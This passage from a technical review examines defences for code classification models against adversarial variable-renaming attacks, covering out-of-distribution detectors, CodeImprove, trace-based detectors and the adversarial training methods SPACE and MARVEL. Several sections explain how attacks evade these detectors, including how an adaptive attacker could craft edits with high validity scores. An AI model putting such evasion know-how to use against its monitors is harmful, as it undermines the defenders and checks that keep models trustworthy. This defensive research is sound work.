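for every other comment tⱼ in the batch. This penalty disappears once the right comment is more similar to the code than the wrong one by at least 0.2. For an outlier, the penalty is max(0, sim(tⱼ, cₖ) − 0.2), which pushes its code cₖ away from every comment, including its own.

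COOD+ also has a small classifier that receives the two vectors, their difference and their sum. It learns to output the probability that a pair is ordinary, P_BC. The final score combines both parts:

P(ordinary) = σ(sim(t, c)) × P_BC

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Since cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the first factor ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73, while the classifier's factor can take any value from 0 to 1. For example, an ordinary pair with a similarity of 0.8 and a P_BC of 0.9 scores 0.62. With the wrong comment, the similarity might drop to 0 and the score to 0.45. If the comment matches but the classifier detects a bug and outputs 0.1, the score is only 0.07.

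### What COOD and COOD+ detected

The ordinary data were functions from GitHub with their comments. Yan and colleagues tested four kinds of outlier:

- questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow
- functions paired with the wrong comment
- comments with some of their words shuffled
- functions with an inserted bug, in which one variable stands where the programmer meant another

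The table shows the AUROC for Python. The first column of figures gives the best result among six baselines that, like COOD, trained without outliers. Energy-based outlier exposure is an existing method that, like COOD+, trains on a few outliers.

| Outliers | Best baseline without outliers | COOD | Energy-based outlier exposure | COOD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.826 | 0.866 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
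| Wrong comment | 0.732 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
| Shuffled comment | 0.680 | 0.728 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Inserted bug | 0.539 | 0.492 | 0.948 | 0.979 |

COOD recognises wrong comments, the task it trained for, almost perfectly. The inserted bugs, which change only a variable name, are the closest of the four to a renaming edit, and COOD detected them no better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.492 for Python and 0.487 for Java. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 94% of the bugs in Python and 95% in Java, while flagging 5% of functions at random would miss 95%.

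COOD+ did far better on the bugs, with an AUROC of 0.979 for Python and 0.911 for Java. Most of this performance came from the classifier, since the AUROC for Python was only 0.526 without it. But the classifier was trained on bugs from the same generator as the test bugs. Yan and colleagues did not test COOD+ on a kind of outlier missing from its training, so the results don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack.

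Unlike adversarial edits, the inserted bugs also weren't chosen to mislead a particular model. They put a variable where it doesn't belong, which a classifier can learn to notice, while consistently renaming a variable creates no such mismatch.

COOD would be hard to use as a filter for a defect detector because it needs a comment with the code. Yan and colleagues did not apply it to defect or clone detection, since the existing datasets mostly lack comments. They tested its practical value on code search, in which a model finds the function that fits a description. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right function in the results, multiplied by 100. Replacing 15% of the Python test data with outliers lowered GraphCodeBERT's score from 69.2 to 65.9. Filtering with COOD+ raised it to 73.1, while removing exactly the outliers raised it only to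 70.2. As Yan and colleagues suggest, COOD+ probably also discarded some ordinary pairs that were hard to match. This raises the average, but users whose inputs the filter rejects get no answer.

### LEO and unfamiliar weaknesses

LEO, which came a year earlier, addresses new kinds of vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues used the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that sorts weaknesses into numbered categories. They trained LEO on functions from one category, such as integer overflow, and tested whether it flagged vulnerable functions from another, such as memory buffer errors.

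LEO selects the statements that seem most relevant to whether a function is vulnerable. It groups the training functions' vectors into clusters and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new function's vector to the nearest cluster. When trained on one category, LEO had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.87 over six pairs of categories, 0.03 to 0.09 above the best competing method for each pair. At 5% false alarms, it still missed between 33% and 77% of the unfamiliar functions. The 33% seems to come from a very small test, since nearly all the miss rates for that pair are multiples of 1/66, which suggests that LEO missed 22 of 66 functions.

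Renaming edits cannot change LEO's scores, because LEO replaces variable names with `var1`, `var2` and so on, and function names with `func1` and the like, before it processes a function. The original and edited versions of `av_fft_init` would therefore get the same score. This protects LEO from the attack, but not a defect detector that runs after it and still reads `CPUArchState`.

### Why a changed answer need not look unusual

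An attack can succeed without triggering an alarm. Suppose, for example, that a model represents each function by a single number. Defective functions have a mean of −2 and sound ones a mean of +2, both with a variance of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The model classifies a function as defective if its number is below 0 and as sound if it is above 0. Because the variance is 1, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest mean, and the alarm is triggered when that distance reaches 3.

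| Function | Position | Answer | Highest class probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.3 | Defective | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| After a small edit | +0.2 | Sound | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| After a larger edit | +1.0 | Sound | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The small edit changes the answer but increases the distance by only 0.1. Every point between the two means is within 2 of one of them, so the detector cannot flag an edit that ends there. The edited function would still pass under a stricter threshold of about 1.84, which gives 5% false alarms.

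MSP does a little better. At the same false alarm rate, it flags anything with a probability below about 0.85, including the edited function. But it also flags the original, so it has detected that the function is near the boundary, not that it was edited. Neither score flags the larger edit, which makes the function look more typical than it did before the attack by raising its probability and shortening its distance.

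The detector can also flag code that the model classifies correctly. A sound function at +6, for example, has a distance of 4, but it is on the correct side of the boundary and the model classifies it with near certainty.

### Edits that do look unusual

Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, so an edit can also move an input away from both classes. Suppose the model in the example had a second number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes. An edit that moved the function from (−0.3, 0) to (0.2, 3) would put it at a distance of √(1.8² + 3²), or about 3.5, which would trigger the alarm.

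A strange name could make a program unlike the training data. For example, the attack of Yefet and colleagues produced the name `scsqbhj`, which hardly any training program would contain. The paper on UniCode, a defence that standardises names, claims that renaming creates out-of-distribution inputs. CodeImprove, which adapts programs to suit a model, first uses a validity score to find inputs the model is likely to get wrong.

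Researchers could measure how often renaming has this effect by scoring the same functions before and after successful attacks. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues did this, so the evidence is only indirect.

Mu and colleagues claim that over 80% of the examples from leading renaming attacks are detectable, based on GPT-4's ratings of how natural the code looked. But these ratings measure whether names suit the code, not how far the code is from a classifier's training data. GPT-4 may give a low rating to a name that barely changes the classifier's representation of the code.

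Similarity measurements, however, suggest that a detector might miss adversarial edits. Duan and colleagues compared the vectors of original and attacked code and found average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.98 for ALERT and about 0.98 for Beam-Attack. The lowest average for any of the five attacks they tested was 0.93. The edits changed the models' answers but changed the code's overall representation very little. A detector might still catch them, because language models often give even unrelated texts similar vectors, and the Mahalanobis distance can magnify a small shift in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

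Detection probably also depends on how many names an attack changes. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023), which introduced RNNS, compares three attacks on the same program. MHM renamed almost every variable and preferred long names, ALERT renamed two, and RNNS renamed only `b` to `h`. A detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the MHM version, but the RNNS version is probably harder to flag because `h` is about as ordinary a variable name as `b`.

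## Checking a model's layers and adapting the program with CodeImprove

The probability and Mahalanobis scores use only what comes out at the end of the network. An edit that looks ordinary there may still leave traces in earlier layers. *CodeImprove* (Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang, 2025) checks whether the intermediate layers support the model's final answer. If they don't, it rewrites the program and runs the model again. The tests covered errors that the models made on ordinary code and included no adversarial edits.

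### What earlier layers can reveal

CodeBERT has twelve layers, and Rathnasuriya and colleagues argue that different layers emphasize different features of a program, such as its structure or its variable names. They also cite earlier work in which shallow layers of code models did better than deep ones on some tasks. An early layer may therefore still contain evidence for the right answer that later layers have lost.

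That evidence is hard to use directly, because an intermediate vector has no class attached to it. CodeImprove therefore builds a sub-model for each layer. Each sub-model consists of the original network up to that layer, with its weights frozen, and one new layer trained to predict the task's labels. During training, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, which makes the sub-models more varied. Training one sub-model takes 15 to 21 minutes, depending on the task. The original model stays unchanged, but the defender needs labelled data and the model's weights.

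The trained layer is essential. When Rathnasuriya and colleagues computed the same score from the intermediate vectors without training, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.451 to 0.607, compared with 0.781 to 0.924 with training.

### The validity score

CodeImprove calls an input "out of scope" if the model is likely to misclassify it. It estimates this as follows:

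1. The full model gives its answer, the class l.
2. Each sub-model k gives a probability pₖ for every class.
3. If l is also the sub-model's top class, the sub-model's score is pₖ(l) plus its lead over the second class. Otherwise the score is pₖ(l) minus the top class's lead over l.
4. The validity score is a weighted average of these scores. The weighting, which gives deeper layers more influence, comes from Dissector, an earlier method for checking inputs.
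5. If the validity score is at or below a threshold, CodeImprove flags the input.

The paper describes the two cases in step 3 as correct and incorrect predictions. Nobody knows the correct label when the system is in use, so the test has to check whether the sub-model agrees with the full model.

With two classes, both cases reduce to the same formula, 3pₖ(l) − 1. Suppose a model wrongly calls an edited function sound, with a probability of 0.9, and there are only three sub-models:

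| Layer | Weight | Probability of "sound" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Late | 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The weighted average is 0.225. CodeImprove's threshold for vulnerability detection is 0.3, so it would flag this function, even though a probability of 0.9 would not look suspicious. But if another edit had moved the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the score would be 1.35 and CodeImprove would not flag the function.

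Rathnasuriya and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 for vulnerability detection and 0.2 for defect prediction, and used these values for all three models they tested. By the formula, a score of 0.3 means that the sub-models give the model's answer an average probability of about 0.43. CodeImprove therefore flags a function when the sub-models, on average, give the other answer a higher probability. A team with a different task would need labelled examples to find its own threshold.

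### Fifteen ways to rewrite a program

Flagged programs go to the second stage, which searches for an equivalent version with a higher validity score. It has fifteen transformations to work with:

| What changes | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Names | Rename variables and functions |
| Loops | `for` to `while`, `while` to `for`, `do` to `while` |
| Branches | `else if` to a nested `if`, the reverse, `switch` to `if` |
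| Expressions and declarations | `a < b` to `b > a`, `i++` to `i = i + 1`, `i += 1` to `i = i + 1`, `0` to `8 - 8`, `int b = 0;` to `int b; b = 0;` |
| Whole statements | Insert code that never runs, reorder independent statements, delete comments and debugging output |

For renaming, CodeImprove hides each name in turn and measures how much the model's output drops. It then replaces the most influential names with suggestions from RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as CodeBERT. ALERT finds its replacement names in much the same way.

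The search is a genetic algorithm:

1. Apply each transformation to the flagged program, at every place where it fits. This gives the starting set of candidates.
2. Compute each candidate's validity score and keep the better half.
3. Create new candidates by applying sequences of transformations, plus a random extra one, to those that remain.
4. Take the candidate with the highest score. Stop if it is above the threshold, and otherwise start another round from it, up to a maximum of three.

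If the best candidate is above the threshold, the model classifies it instead of the original. Otherwise, CodeImprove keeps the original answer, even though it has flagged that answer as doubtful.

In one test, CodeBERT wrongly found no defect in a program with a validity score of 0.02. CodeImprove split up declarations, reordered statements and rewrote a comparison and an increment. The score rose to 0.74, and CodeBERT's prediction changed to "wrong output", which was correct.

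However, a higher score doesn't guarantee a better answer. A rewrite can make the layers agree by changing either the final answer or the earlier layers. If the final answer was wrong and the rewrite changes the earlier layers to match it, the error looks more trustworthy.

The rewrites also don't always preserve behaviour. Deleting debugging output changes what a program prints. More seriously, the project page for *CodeImprove* shows two examples in which `while (t--)` became a loop that tests `t = t - 1`. The original loop tests `t` before subtracting 1, and the new one tests it afterwards, so if `t` starts at 3, the original runs three times and the new one runs twice. Contest programs like these often use `t` to count test cases, and the rewritten version would skip the last one. In one of the examples this was the only change, and the project page presents it as a successful correction.

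### Results on ordinary code

The tests covered CodeBERT, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT on two tasks. For vulnerability detection, the models classified C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU as vulnerable or not. For defect prediction, they sorted programs from the contest site CodeChef into four classes: no defect, wrong output, timeout or runtime error. The test sets contained 2,732 functions and 6,764 programs.

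Dissector was the main baseline for detection. "Errors flagged" is the share of the model's wrong answers that CodeImprove flagged, and the last column is the share of the model's right answers that CodeImprove flagged.

| Task and model | AUROC, Dissector | AUROC, CodeImprove | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | 0.850 | 0.876 | 70.4% | 13.7% |
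| Vulnerability, RoBERTa | 0.819 | 0.825 | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | 0.757 | 0.781 | 47.2% | 13.0% |
| Defects, CodeBERT | 0.889 | 0.911 | 57.9% | 3.0% |
| Defects, RoBERTa | 0.828 | 0.924 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 0.873 | 0.909 | 56.1% | 3.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from reading the layers, which Dissector already did. In vulnerability detection, CodeImprove without dropout has exactly the same AUROCs as Dissector. Dissector compares the same probabilities by ratio instead of by difference, and with only two classes, both scores rank the inputs in the same order. The small improvement on this task therefore comes from dropout, not from CodeImprove's formula.

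Ten measures based on the model's outputs did far worse, with AUROCs of at most 0.624. These figures are less reliable, because some of them are inconsistent. One measure was the highest class probability and another was 1 minus that probability, so their AUROCs should be equal, or add up to 1 if one was scored in the opposite direction. For CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, the paper gives 0.552 and 0.589.

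The second stage was compared with choosing transformations at random and with InputReflector, a method from image recognition that looks up the most similar training example and uses its label. The table shows accuracy.

| Task and model | Original model | InputReflector | Random search | CodeImprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | 62.74% | 62.48% | 64.86% | 71.52% |
| Vulnerability, RoBERTa | 61.56% | 62.48% | 63.57% | 68.81% |
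| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | 62.40% | 62.81% | 63.21% | 65.26% |
| Defects, CodeBERT | 81.98% | 80.85% | 82.17% | 84.53% |
| Defects, RoBERTa | 80.02% | 79.73% | 80.95% | 82.91% |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 81.91% | 80.32% | 82.12% | 83.45% |

The gain of 8.78 percentage points in the paper's abstract is for CodeBERT in vulnerability detection. For defects, the gains were between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The abstract also includes a relative improvement of 51.28%, which compares the gain with the gap between the model's accuracy on training and test data.

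The following counts are approximate, calculated from the published rates for the best case. CodeBERT got 1,018 of the 2,732 functions wrong. CodeImprove flagged 717 of those and corrected 286. It also flagged 235 functions that CodeBERT had got right, and caused CodeBERT to get about 45 of them wrong.

Adapting an input took 50 to 59 seconds, so adapting the 952 flagged functions would take about 13 hours. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023) report in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* that CodeDenoise, which only replaces names, takes an average of 0.48 seconds per input.

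### Reversing the answer instead

In a two-class task, a defender who trusts the validity score could reverse the model's answer for every flagged function instead of rewriting the code. With CodeBERT, this would correct 717 errors and introduce 235, raising accuracy to about 80%. The same calculation gives 76% for RoBERTa and 72% for GraphCodeBERT. Each figure is about seven points or more above what CodeImprove achieved with its slow search.

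An accuracy of 80% is also suspiciously high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested seven models on the same dataset, including four with three to seven billion parameters, and the best was 64.31% accurate. Reaching 80% would mean that CodeBERT's intermediate layers, with one simple classifier on each, contain far more information about vulnerabilities than any of those models used. That is possible, but a flaw in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into the scores, seems at least as likely. The AUROCs for vulnerability detection need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

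*Beyond Confidence* also reports results more favorable to ordinary confidence scores. It measures accuracy as the model withholds an increasing share of its least confident answers, then averages the results. For CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, several simple scores reached about 0.754. An uninformative score would get 0.633, the model's accuracy when it withholds nothing, and a perfect score would get about 0.92. The simple scores are therefore weak but clearly better than chance. The study compares thirteen scores but doesn't include CodeImprove's validity score, so it doesn't settle how much checking the layers adds.

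### The 2026 extension

In *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, published in spring 2026, Rathnasuriya and Yang propose applying the same two stages to models that write code. A generated program has no single class probability to check, so they suggest other warning signs, such as a sudden drop in token probability during generation, or substantially different programs in response to slightly different wordings of the same request.

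The system could adapt a doubtful request by rewording it, reordering its constraints or renaming variables in the accompanying code. Rathnasuriya and Yang also suggest guiding the model's internal vectors during generation, and letting the model revise earlier parts of a program when the warning signs appear.

All of this is a proposal. The only results for code generation are for existing uncertainty measures, tested on two standard benchmarks with DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. Their AUROCs for recognising wrong programs ranged from 0.466 to 0.666. These results suggest that a better warning sign is needed, but they don't show that the proposed ones would work.

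The paper has a new result for vulnerability detection. The system shifts the program's internal vector a limited distance in the direction that raises the validity score, instead of rewriting the program.

| Method | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.36% | 62.99% |
| Rewriting the program | 71.52% | 65.26% |
| Shifting the vector | 76.75% | 68.32% |

The accuracies for rewriting are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so they don't independently confirm its results. Shifting the vector did better than rewriting and took only 2 to 3 seconds per input. But it depends on the same validity score, so the doubts about that score apply here too.

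Rathnasuriya and Yang say they confirmed, by comparing outputs, that both methods preserved what the programs do. The claim about rewriting is hard to reconcile with the `t = t - 1` examples. It is unclear what they could have compared for shifted vectors, because that method never produces a new program to run. The original code is unchanged, but nothing guarantees that the shifted vector still represents it.

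### Tracing CodeBERT under attack

A master's thesis from National Chengchi University in Taiwan did test adversarial edits. Huang (2024), in *Natural Attack and Defense for Pre-trained Models of Code Analysis*, recorded the function calls that CodeBERT's software makes while it processes a program. The traces contain the number of calls, their return values and how long they took. Huang then trained a neural network to tell from these traces whether ALERT had edited the program. The thesis reports accuracies for two features taken from the traces:

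| Programs | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 72.2% |
| Malicious | 70% | 89.1% |
| Both | 69.3% | 71.6% |

The 89.1% is for malicious programs only. A defender can't tell in advance which group an unknown program belongs to, so the last row is the most relevant, and the better feature reached just 71.6% there. If half of the programs were edited, guessing would give 50%.

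It isn't obvious why some of these measurements should help. CodeBERT runs nearly the same calculations on any two inputs of the same length, so the number of calls depends little on their content, and running times also depend on the machine. The return values are more promising because they can include the model's internal vectors. The detector was also trained on ALERT's edits and tested on more of them, so its accuracy on other attacks could be lower.

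### NeuroTrace and other kinds of data

In *NeuroTrace* (April 2026), Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues mainly study whether such a detector can recognise unfamiliar attacks. They tested images and malware, but not source code. The malware classifiers received lists of features extracted from programs, and the attacks changed those features.

NeuroTrace records a network's activity as a graph. Each node is a neuron, or a group of neurons, whose output exceeds a threshold for the given input. The edges show which nodes feed into which, and how strongly. A second network learns to tell the graphs of normal inputs apart from those of attacked ones. The method is based on the idea that an attack disturbs how information flows through the whole network, and that different attacks do so in similar ways.

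The most relevant experiment used CIFAR-10 images. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the detector on attacks that use the model's weights and tested it on attacks that don't, then did the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100% for all six attacks. In the worst case, the detector missed 6.7% of the attacked images.

The tests behind these impressive figures appear to have been tiny. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/30 or 1/60, which suggests that each test used 30 normal and 30 attacked images, and that the detector missed at most two images in any test. The attacks were also unusually strong. They could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, about ten times the usual limit for these images. Renaming one variable is a much smaller change. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

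NeuroTrace's running time is also unclear. The paper says in one place that extracting a graph takes 5 to 25 milliseconds, but its table of measurements gives 4 to 25 seconds. The discussion uses the slower figures and recommends the method mainly for investigations after the fact.

### Errors that the layers agree on

Unlike these two detectors, which are designed to recognise attacks, a validity score identifies inputs that the model handles badly, whether because of an adversarial edit, an unfamiliar coding style or a hard problem. This is useful to a team that wants fewer errors of any kind, but an alarm is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 functions contain a successful adversarial edit, and that CodeImprove flags 70% of them, the same share as for CodeBERT's ordinary errors. It would also flag about 35% of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in fifty would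 be due to an attack.

CodeImprove also doesn't flag errors when the layers agree. It missed between 30% and 53% of the wrong answers in the published tests. A model that relies on names may do so in every layer, and then `CPUArchState` would mislead the sub-models as well as the full model.

Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't solve this. Rathnasuriya and Yang applied three standard calibration methods, which aim to adjust scores so that answers given 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. For one score on CodeBERT, calibration reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but the score was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This kind of calibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does.

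An adaptive attacker could produce such errors deliberately. With access to the model's weights, they could train similar sub-models and keep only edits that change the answer and have a high validity score. CodeImprove's search also looks for rewrites with a high score, and it has no way to check whether the resulting answer is right.

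## Smoothing a model's representation of code with SPACE and MARVEL

CodeImprove does not change the model's weights and looks for doubtful answers afterwards. Representation smoothing needs access to the weights because it retrains the model so that small changes to the vectors that represent names no longer change its answer. The retrained model classifies whatever program it receives, without flagging or removing edits.

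*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) introduced SPACE, an early method of this kind for code. *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced MARVEL at a conference in October 2024. Both papers report large gains, but Wang and colleagues also tested SPACE and found almost no benefit.

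### Searching for the worst shift

Adversarial training on real edits is slow because finding the worst edit means searching through combinations of names and rewrites. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, kept the search manageable by allowing only one transformation per program during training. Their models also resisted longer sequences of transformations, but Li and colleagues considered the method too complicated to be practical. They moved the search to the vectors in the model's first layer, which can change by any amount:

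min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(φ(X) + δ), y ) ]

This is the adversarial training objective again, except that δ is now a shift of vectors instead of an edit. θ is the weights, L is the loss and y is the correct label. φ(X) is a table with one vector for each piece of the program X, and δ is a table of the same size. Its length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the limit on that length. f_θ is the rest of the model, and E is the average over the training data.

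No exact method of finding the worst shift is practical for a large network, so training takes a few steps uphill:

δ ← Π( δ + η · g / ‖g‖ )

The gradient g is the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and η is the step length. If δ is longer than ε, Π scales it back to length ε. Training then updates the weights with these shifts applied.

### One shift for every occurrence of a name

Researchers had already used this kind of training on ordinary text, shifting every piece of the text. Li and colleagues saw two problems with doing the same to code. Shifting a keyword could in effect change the program into one with a different correct label. Shifting two occurrences of a variable differently would give it two different vectors, as if someone had renamed it in only one place. SPACE therefore shifts only identifiers and applies the same shift to every occurrence of a name.

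Since the copies share one shift, their gradients add up. Suppose `nbits` were a single piece with a vector of two numbers, and its gradient were (3, 0) in the function's header and (0, 4) in the call. The sum is (3, 4), whose length is 5. With a step length of 0.1, SPACE would shift `nbits` by (0.06, 0.08) in both places. The version for ordinary text would shift it by (0.06, 0) in the header and (0, 0.08) in the call.

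SPACE does the following for each batch of programs:

1. Set every identifier's shift to zero.
2. Run the model on the shifted vectors and compute the loss.
3. Store the gradient for the weights, and move each shift one step uphill.
4. After three passes through steps 2 and 3, update the weights once, using the average of the stored gradients.

The first pass uses the unchanged code, so the model also keeps practising on ordinary inputs.

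The shifts are almost certainly much smaller than the distance between two different names. Li and colleagues used a step length of 0.0005 for defect detection. The published algorithm takes only two steps before the third pass, so no identifier's shift is longer than 0.001 when the model trains on it, whatever the value of ε. Each CodeBERT vector has 768 numbers, so for a name of one piece, a shift of 0.001 changes each number by about 0.00004 on average.

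### What SPACE achieved

The main test was defect detection in C functions. The paper calls the dataset Defects4J but describes a collection from projects such as FFmpeg and QEMU. The table shows GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on unedited code and the success rates of two renaming attacks.

| Training | Accuracy | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Extra copies of the code, rewritten without changing its behaviour | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% |
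| Random shifts of all pieces | 64.41% | 54.89% | 74.75% |
| Worst-case shifts of all pieces | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% |
| Random shifts of identifiers | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% |

SPACE reduced ALERT's success rate by 11.1 percentage points, but ALERT still succeeded on two thirds of the functions that the model had classified correctly. Much of the gain came from choosing identifiers as the pieces to shift, since shifting them randomly gave 7.4 of the 11.1 points against ALERT and 4.9 of the 10.9 points against MHM.

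Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The undefended rate for ALERT also matches the one in the original ALERT paper to two decimal places, so it may come from a different copy of GraphCodeBERT. If it does, it isn't directly comparable with the rate for SPACE.

Accuracy on unedited code, which defences often reduce, also rose, from 62.08% to 66.01% for CodeBERT. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later used this effect more directly in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, shifting identifier vectors to help models recognise rare types of vulnerability. With CodeT5, this raised the F1 score on ordinary code from 62.47% to 74.76%. This score doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

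SPACE also helped with code search. On a test in which all function arguments had names like `arg_0`, it raised GraphCodeBERT's score from 35.2 to 41.3. On a test that combined several program transformations, the model's average score over six languages fell by 2.1 points with SPACE, compared with 6.6 without it. Both test sets were fixed in advance, not generated by attacking the retrained model.

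### MARVEL's two copies

Wang and colleagues wanted to train on stronger noise without losing accuracy, so MARVEL uses two copies of the same model, one that receives noisy vectors and one that receives clean ones.

The noise starts as a random vector from a Gaussian distribution. MARVEL multiplies it by a different factor for each identifier:

rᵢ = m · sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₘ) + 1

Here m is the number of identifiers, and sᵢ is the average attention on identifier i across the model's layers, a rough measure of its influence on the answer. If three names have attention scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their factors are 2.8, 1.9 and 1.3. As in SPACE, all occurrences of a name get the same noise, and gradient steps then make the noise more harmful.

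The two copies learn from the correct labels and from each other:

Loss of the noisy copy = (1 − α) · CE(p_noisy, y) + α · KL(p_clean ‖ p_noisy)

Loss of the clean copy = (1 − α) · CE(p_clean, y) + α · KL(p_noisy ‖ p_clean)

The cross-entropy CE measures how far a copy's probabilities p are from the correct label y. The KL divergence measures how far the two copies' probabilities are from each other, and is zero when they are equal. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3. Suppose a function is defective, and the clean copy assigns a probability of 0.9 to "defective" while the noisy copy assigns 0.6. The clean copy's loss is then about 0.17, and more than half of it comes from the KL divergence. Training therefore pulls the clean copy towards the noisy one even though the clean copy's answer is right. These losses compare only the copies' outputs, although the paper's abstract describes the copies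 as fitting each other's internal parameters.

After this training, MARVEL freezes both copies, concatenates their final vectors and trains a new classifier on the result. At inference, each program goes through both copies, and the noisy copy still receives random noise. This resembles voting over altered inputs, but MARVEL doesn't take a vote or provide a certified radius.

### What MARVEL achieved

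Wang and colleagues tested MARVEL on the code models CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, using five datasets and three attacks: ALERT, MHM and CODA, which changes a program's structure as well as its names. MARVEL reduced attack success in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and the average for each model fell by 27 to 29 percentage points. The table shows the results for CodeBERT, with attack success averaged over the three attacks.

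| Task | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, MARVEL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SPACE | Attack success, MARVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 81.82% | 82.58% | 63.8% | 64.2% | 11.4% |
| Vulnerability detection | 64.39% | 63.18% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 60.0% |
| Defect prediction | 83.06% | 84.27% | 63.2% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| Recognising exercises, Java | 97.06% | 95.59% | 44.3% | 39.7% | 13.3% |
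| Recognising exercises, Python | 97.93% | 96.79% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 20.3% |

The results are weakest for vulnerability detection, the task that matters most for security. On this task, MARVEL cut ALERT's success rate from 58.7% to 30.0%, but it cut MHM's only from 71.1% to 69.9%. CODA still succeeded 80.2% of the time.

No model lost more than 1.47 percentage points of accuracy, but training and inference took about four times as long as with ordinary fine-tuning and needed about twice the memory. The paper's claim that accuracy stayed within 2.43% of the original doesn't match its own results, because GraphCodeBERT gained 3.03 points in authorship attribution, a difference of four files in a test set of only 132.

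Wang and colleagues also removed parts of MARVEL to see what each contributed, again using authorship attribution. For CodeBERT, a single copy trained with noise had an average attack success rate of 16.7%, but its accuracy fell to 78.79%. With two copies, both trained on clean data, the attack success rate was 60.6%, hardly better than with no defence. In this case, the noise provided most of the protection, and the second copy mainly restored the accuracy.

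Some of that protection may come from the random noise that MARVEL adds in use, which makes the confidence scores that guide attacks such as ALERT less reliable. For GraphCodeBERT, the average rate was 76.7% undefended, 66.5% with only the clean copy, which receives no noise, and 34.9% with the whole system. The clean copy was also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. An adaptive attacker could repeat each query and average the results, which would be a harder test of MARVEL.

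### Conflicting tests of SPACE

MARVEL's headline advantage over SPACE is 31.88 percentage points, more than its average advantage of about 28.5 points over no defence. In these tests, SPACE raised the average attack success rate for all three models. But Han and colleagues, who also used SPACE as a baseline, found that it clearly helped. The table compares the results before and after SPACE for defect or vulnerability detection in C functions.

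| Tested by | Model | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GraphCodeBERT | 55.2% → 44.3% | 77.0% → 65.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | GraphCodeBERT | 87.4% → 84.3% | 80.6% → 76.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | CodeBERT | 71.1% → 84.9% | 58.7% → 61.6% |
| Han and colleagues | CodeBERT | 36.1% → 23.4% | 46.8% → 29.9% |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in adapting SPACE to new models and datasets could have affected their results. But their attacks were also much stronger, and MHM succeeded against the undefended CodeBERT twice as often as in Han and colleagues' tests, so SPACE may help only against weaker versions of an attack. Han and colleagues' favourable result is also credible because SPACE competes with their own defence. They found that SPACE took little time to train, at 37 minutes for defect detection and almost three hours for clone detection. On clone detection,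 it reduced average attack success from 21.51% to 12.47%.

### Vectors that belong to no name

Training covers a ball of vectors around each original name, but an attacker has to supply an actual name, and most points in the ball don't correspond to one. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) measured this for language models by shifting the vectors of a text and looking up the token nearest to each shifted vector. The vectors changed considerably, but the nearest tokens stayed the same.

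The names an attacker uses may lie far outside the ball. Suppose the model scores the correct answer 1 point above the next-best answer, and moving a name's vector in the worst direction reduces this lead by 1 per unit of distance. Within a ball of radius 0.5, the lead never falls below 0.5. But a real name at a distance of 3 in the same direction reduces the lead to −2, so the model's answer changes.

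Smoothing can still help with such a name. If training reduces the slope from 1 to 0.3, the model's answer keeps a lead of 0.1 and doesn't change, even though training used nothing close to that name. This works in a linear model because the slope is the same everywhere. A neural network can be flat around the training examples and steep further out, so resistance within the ball doesn't guarantee resistance to real names.

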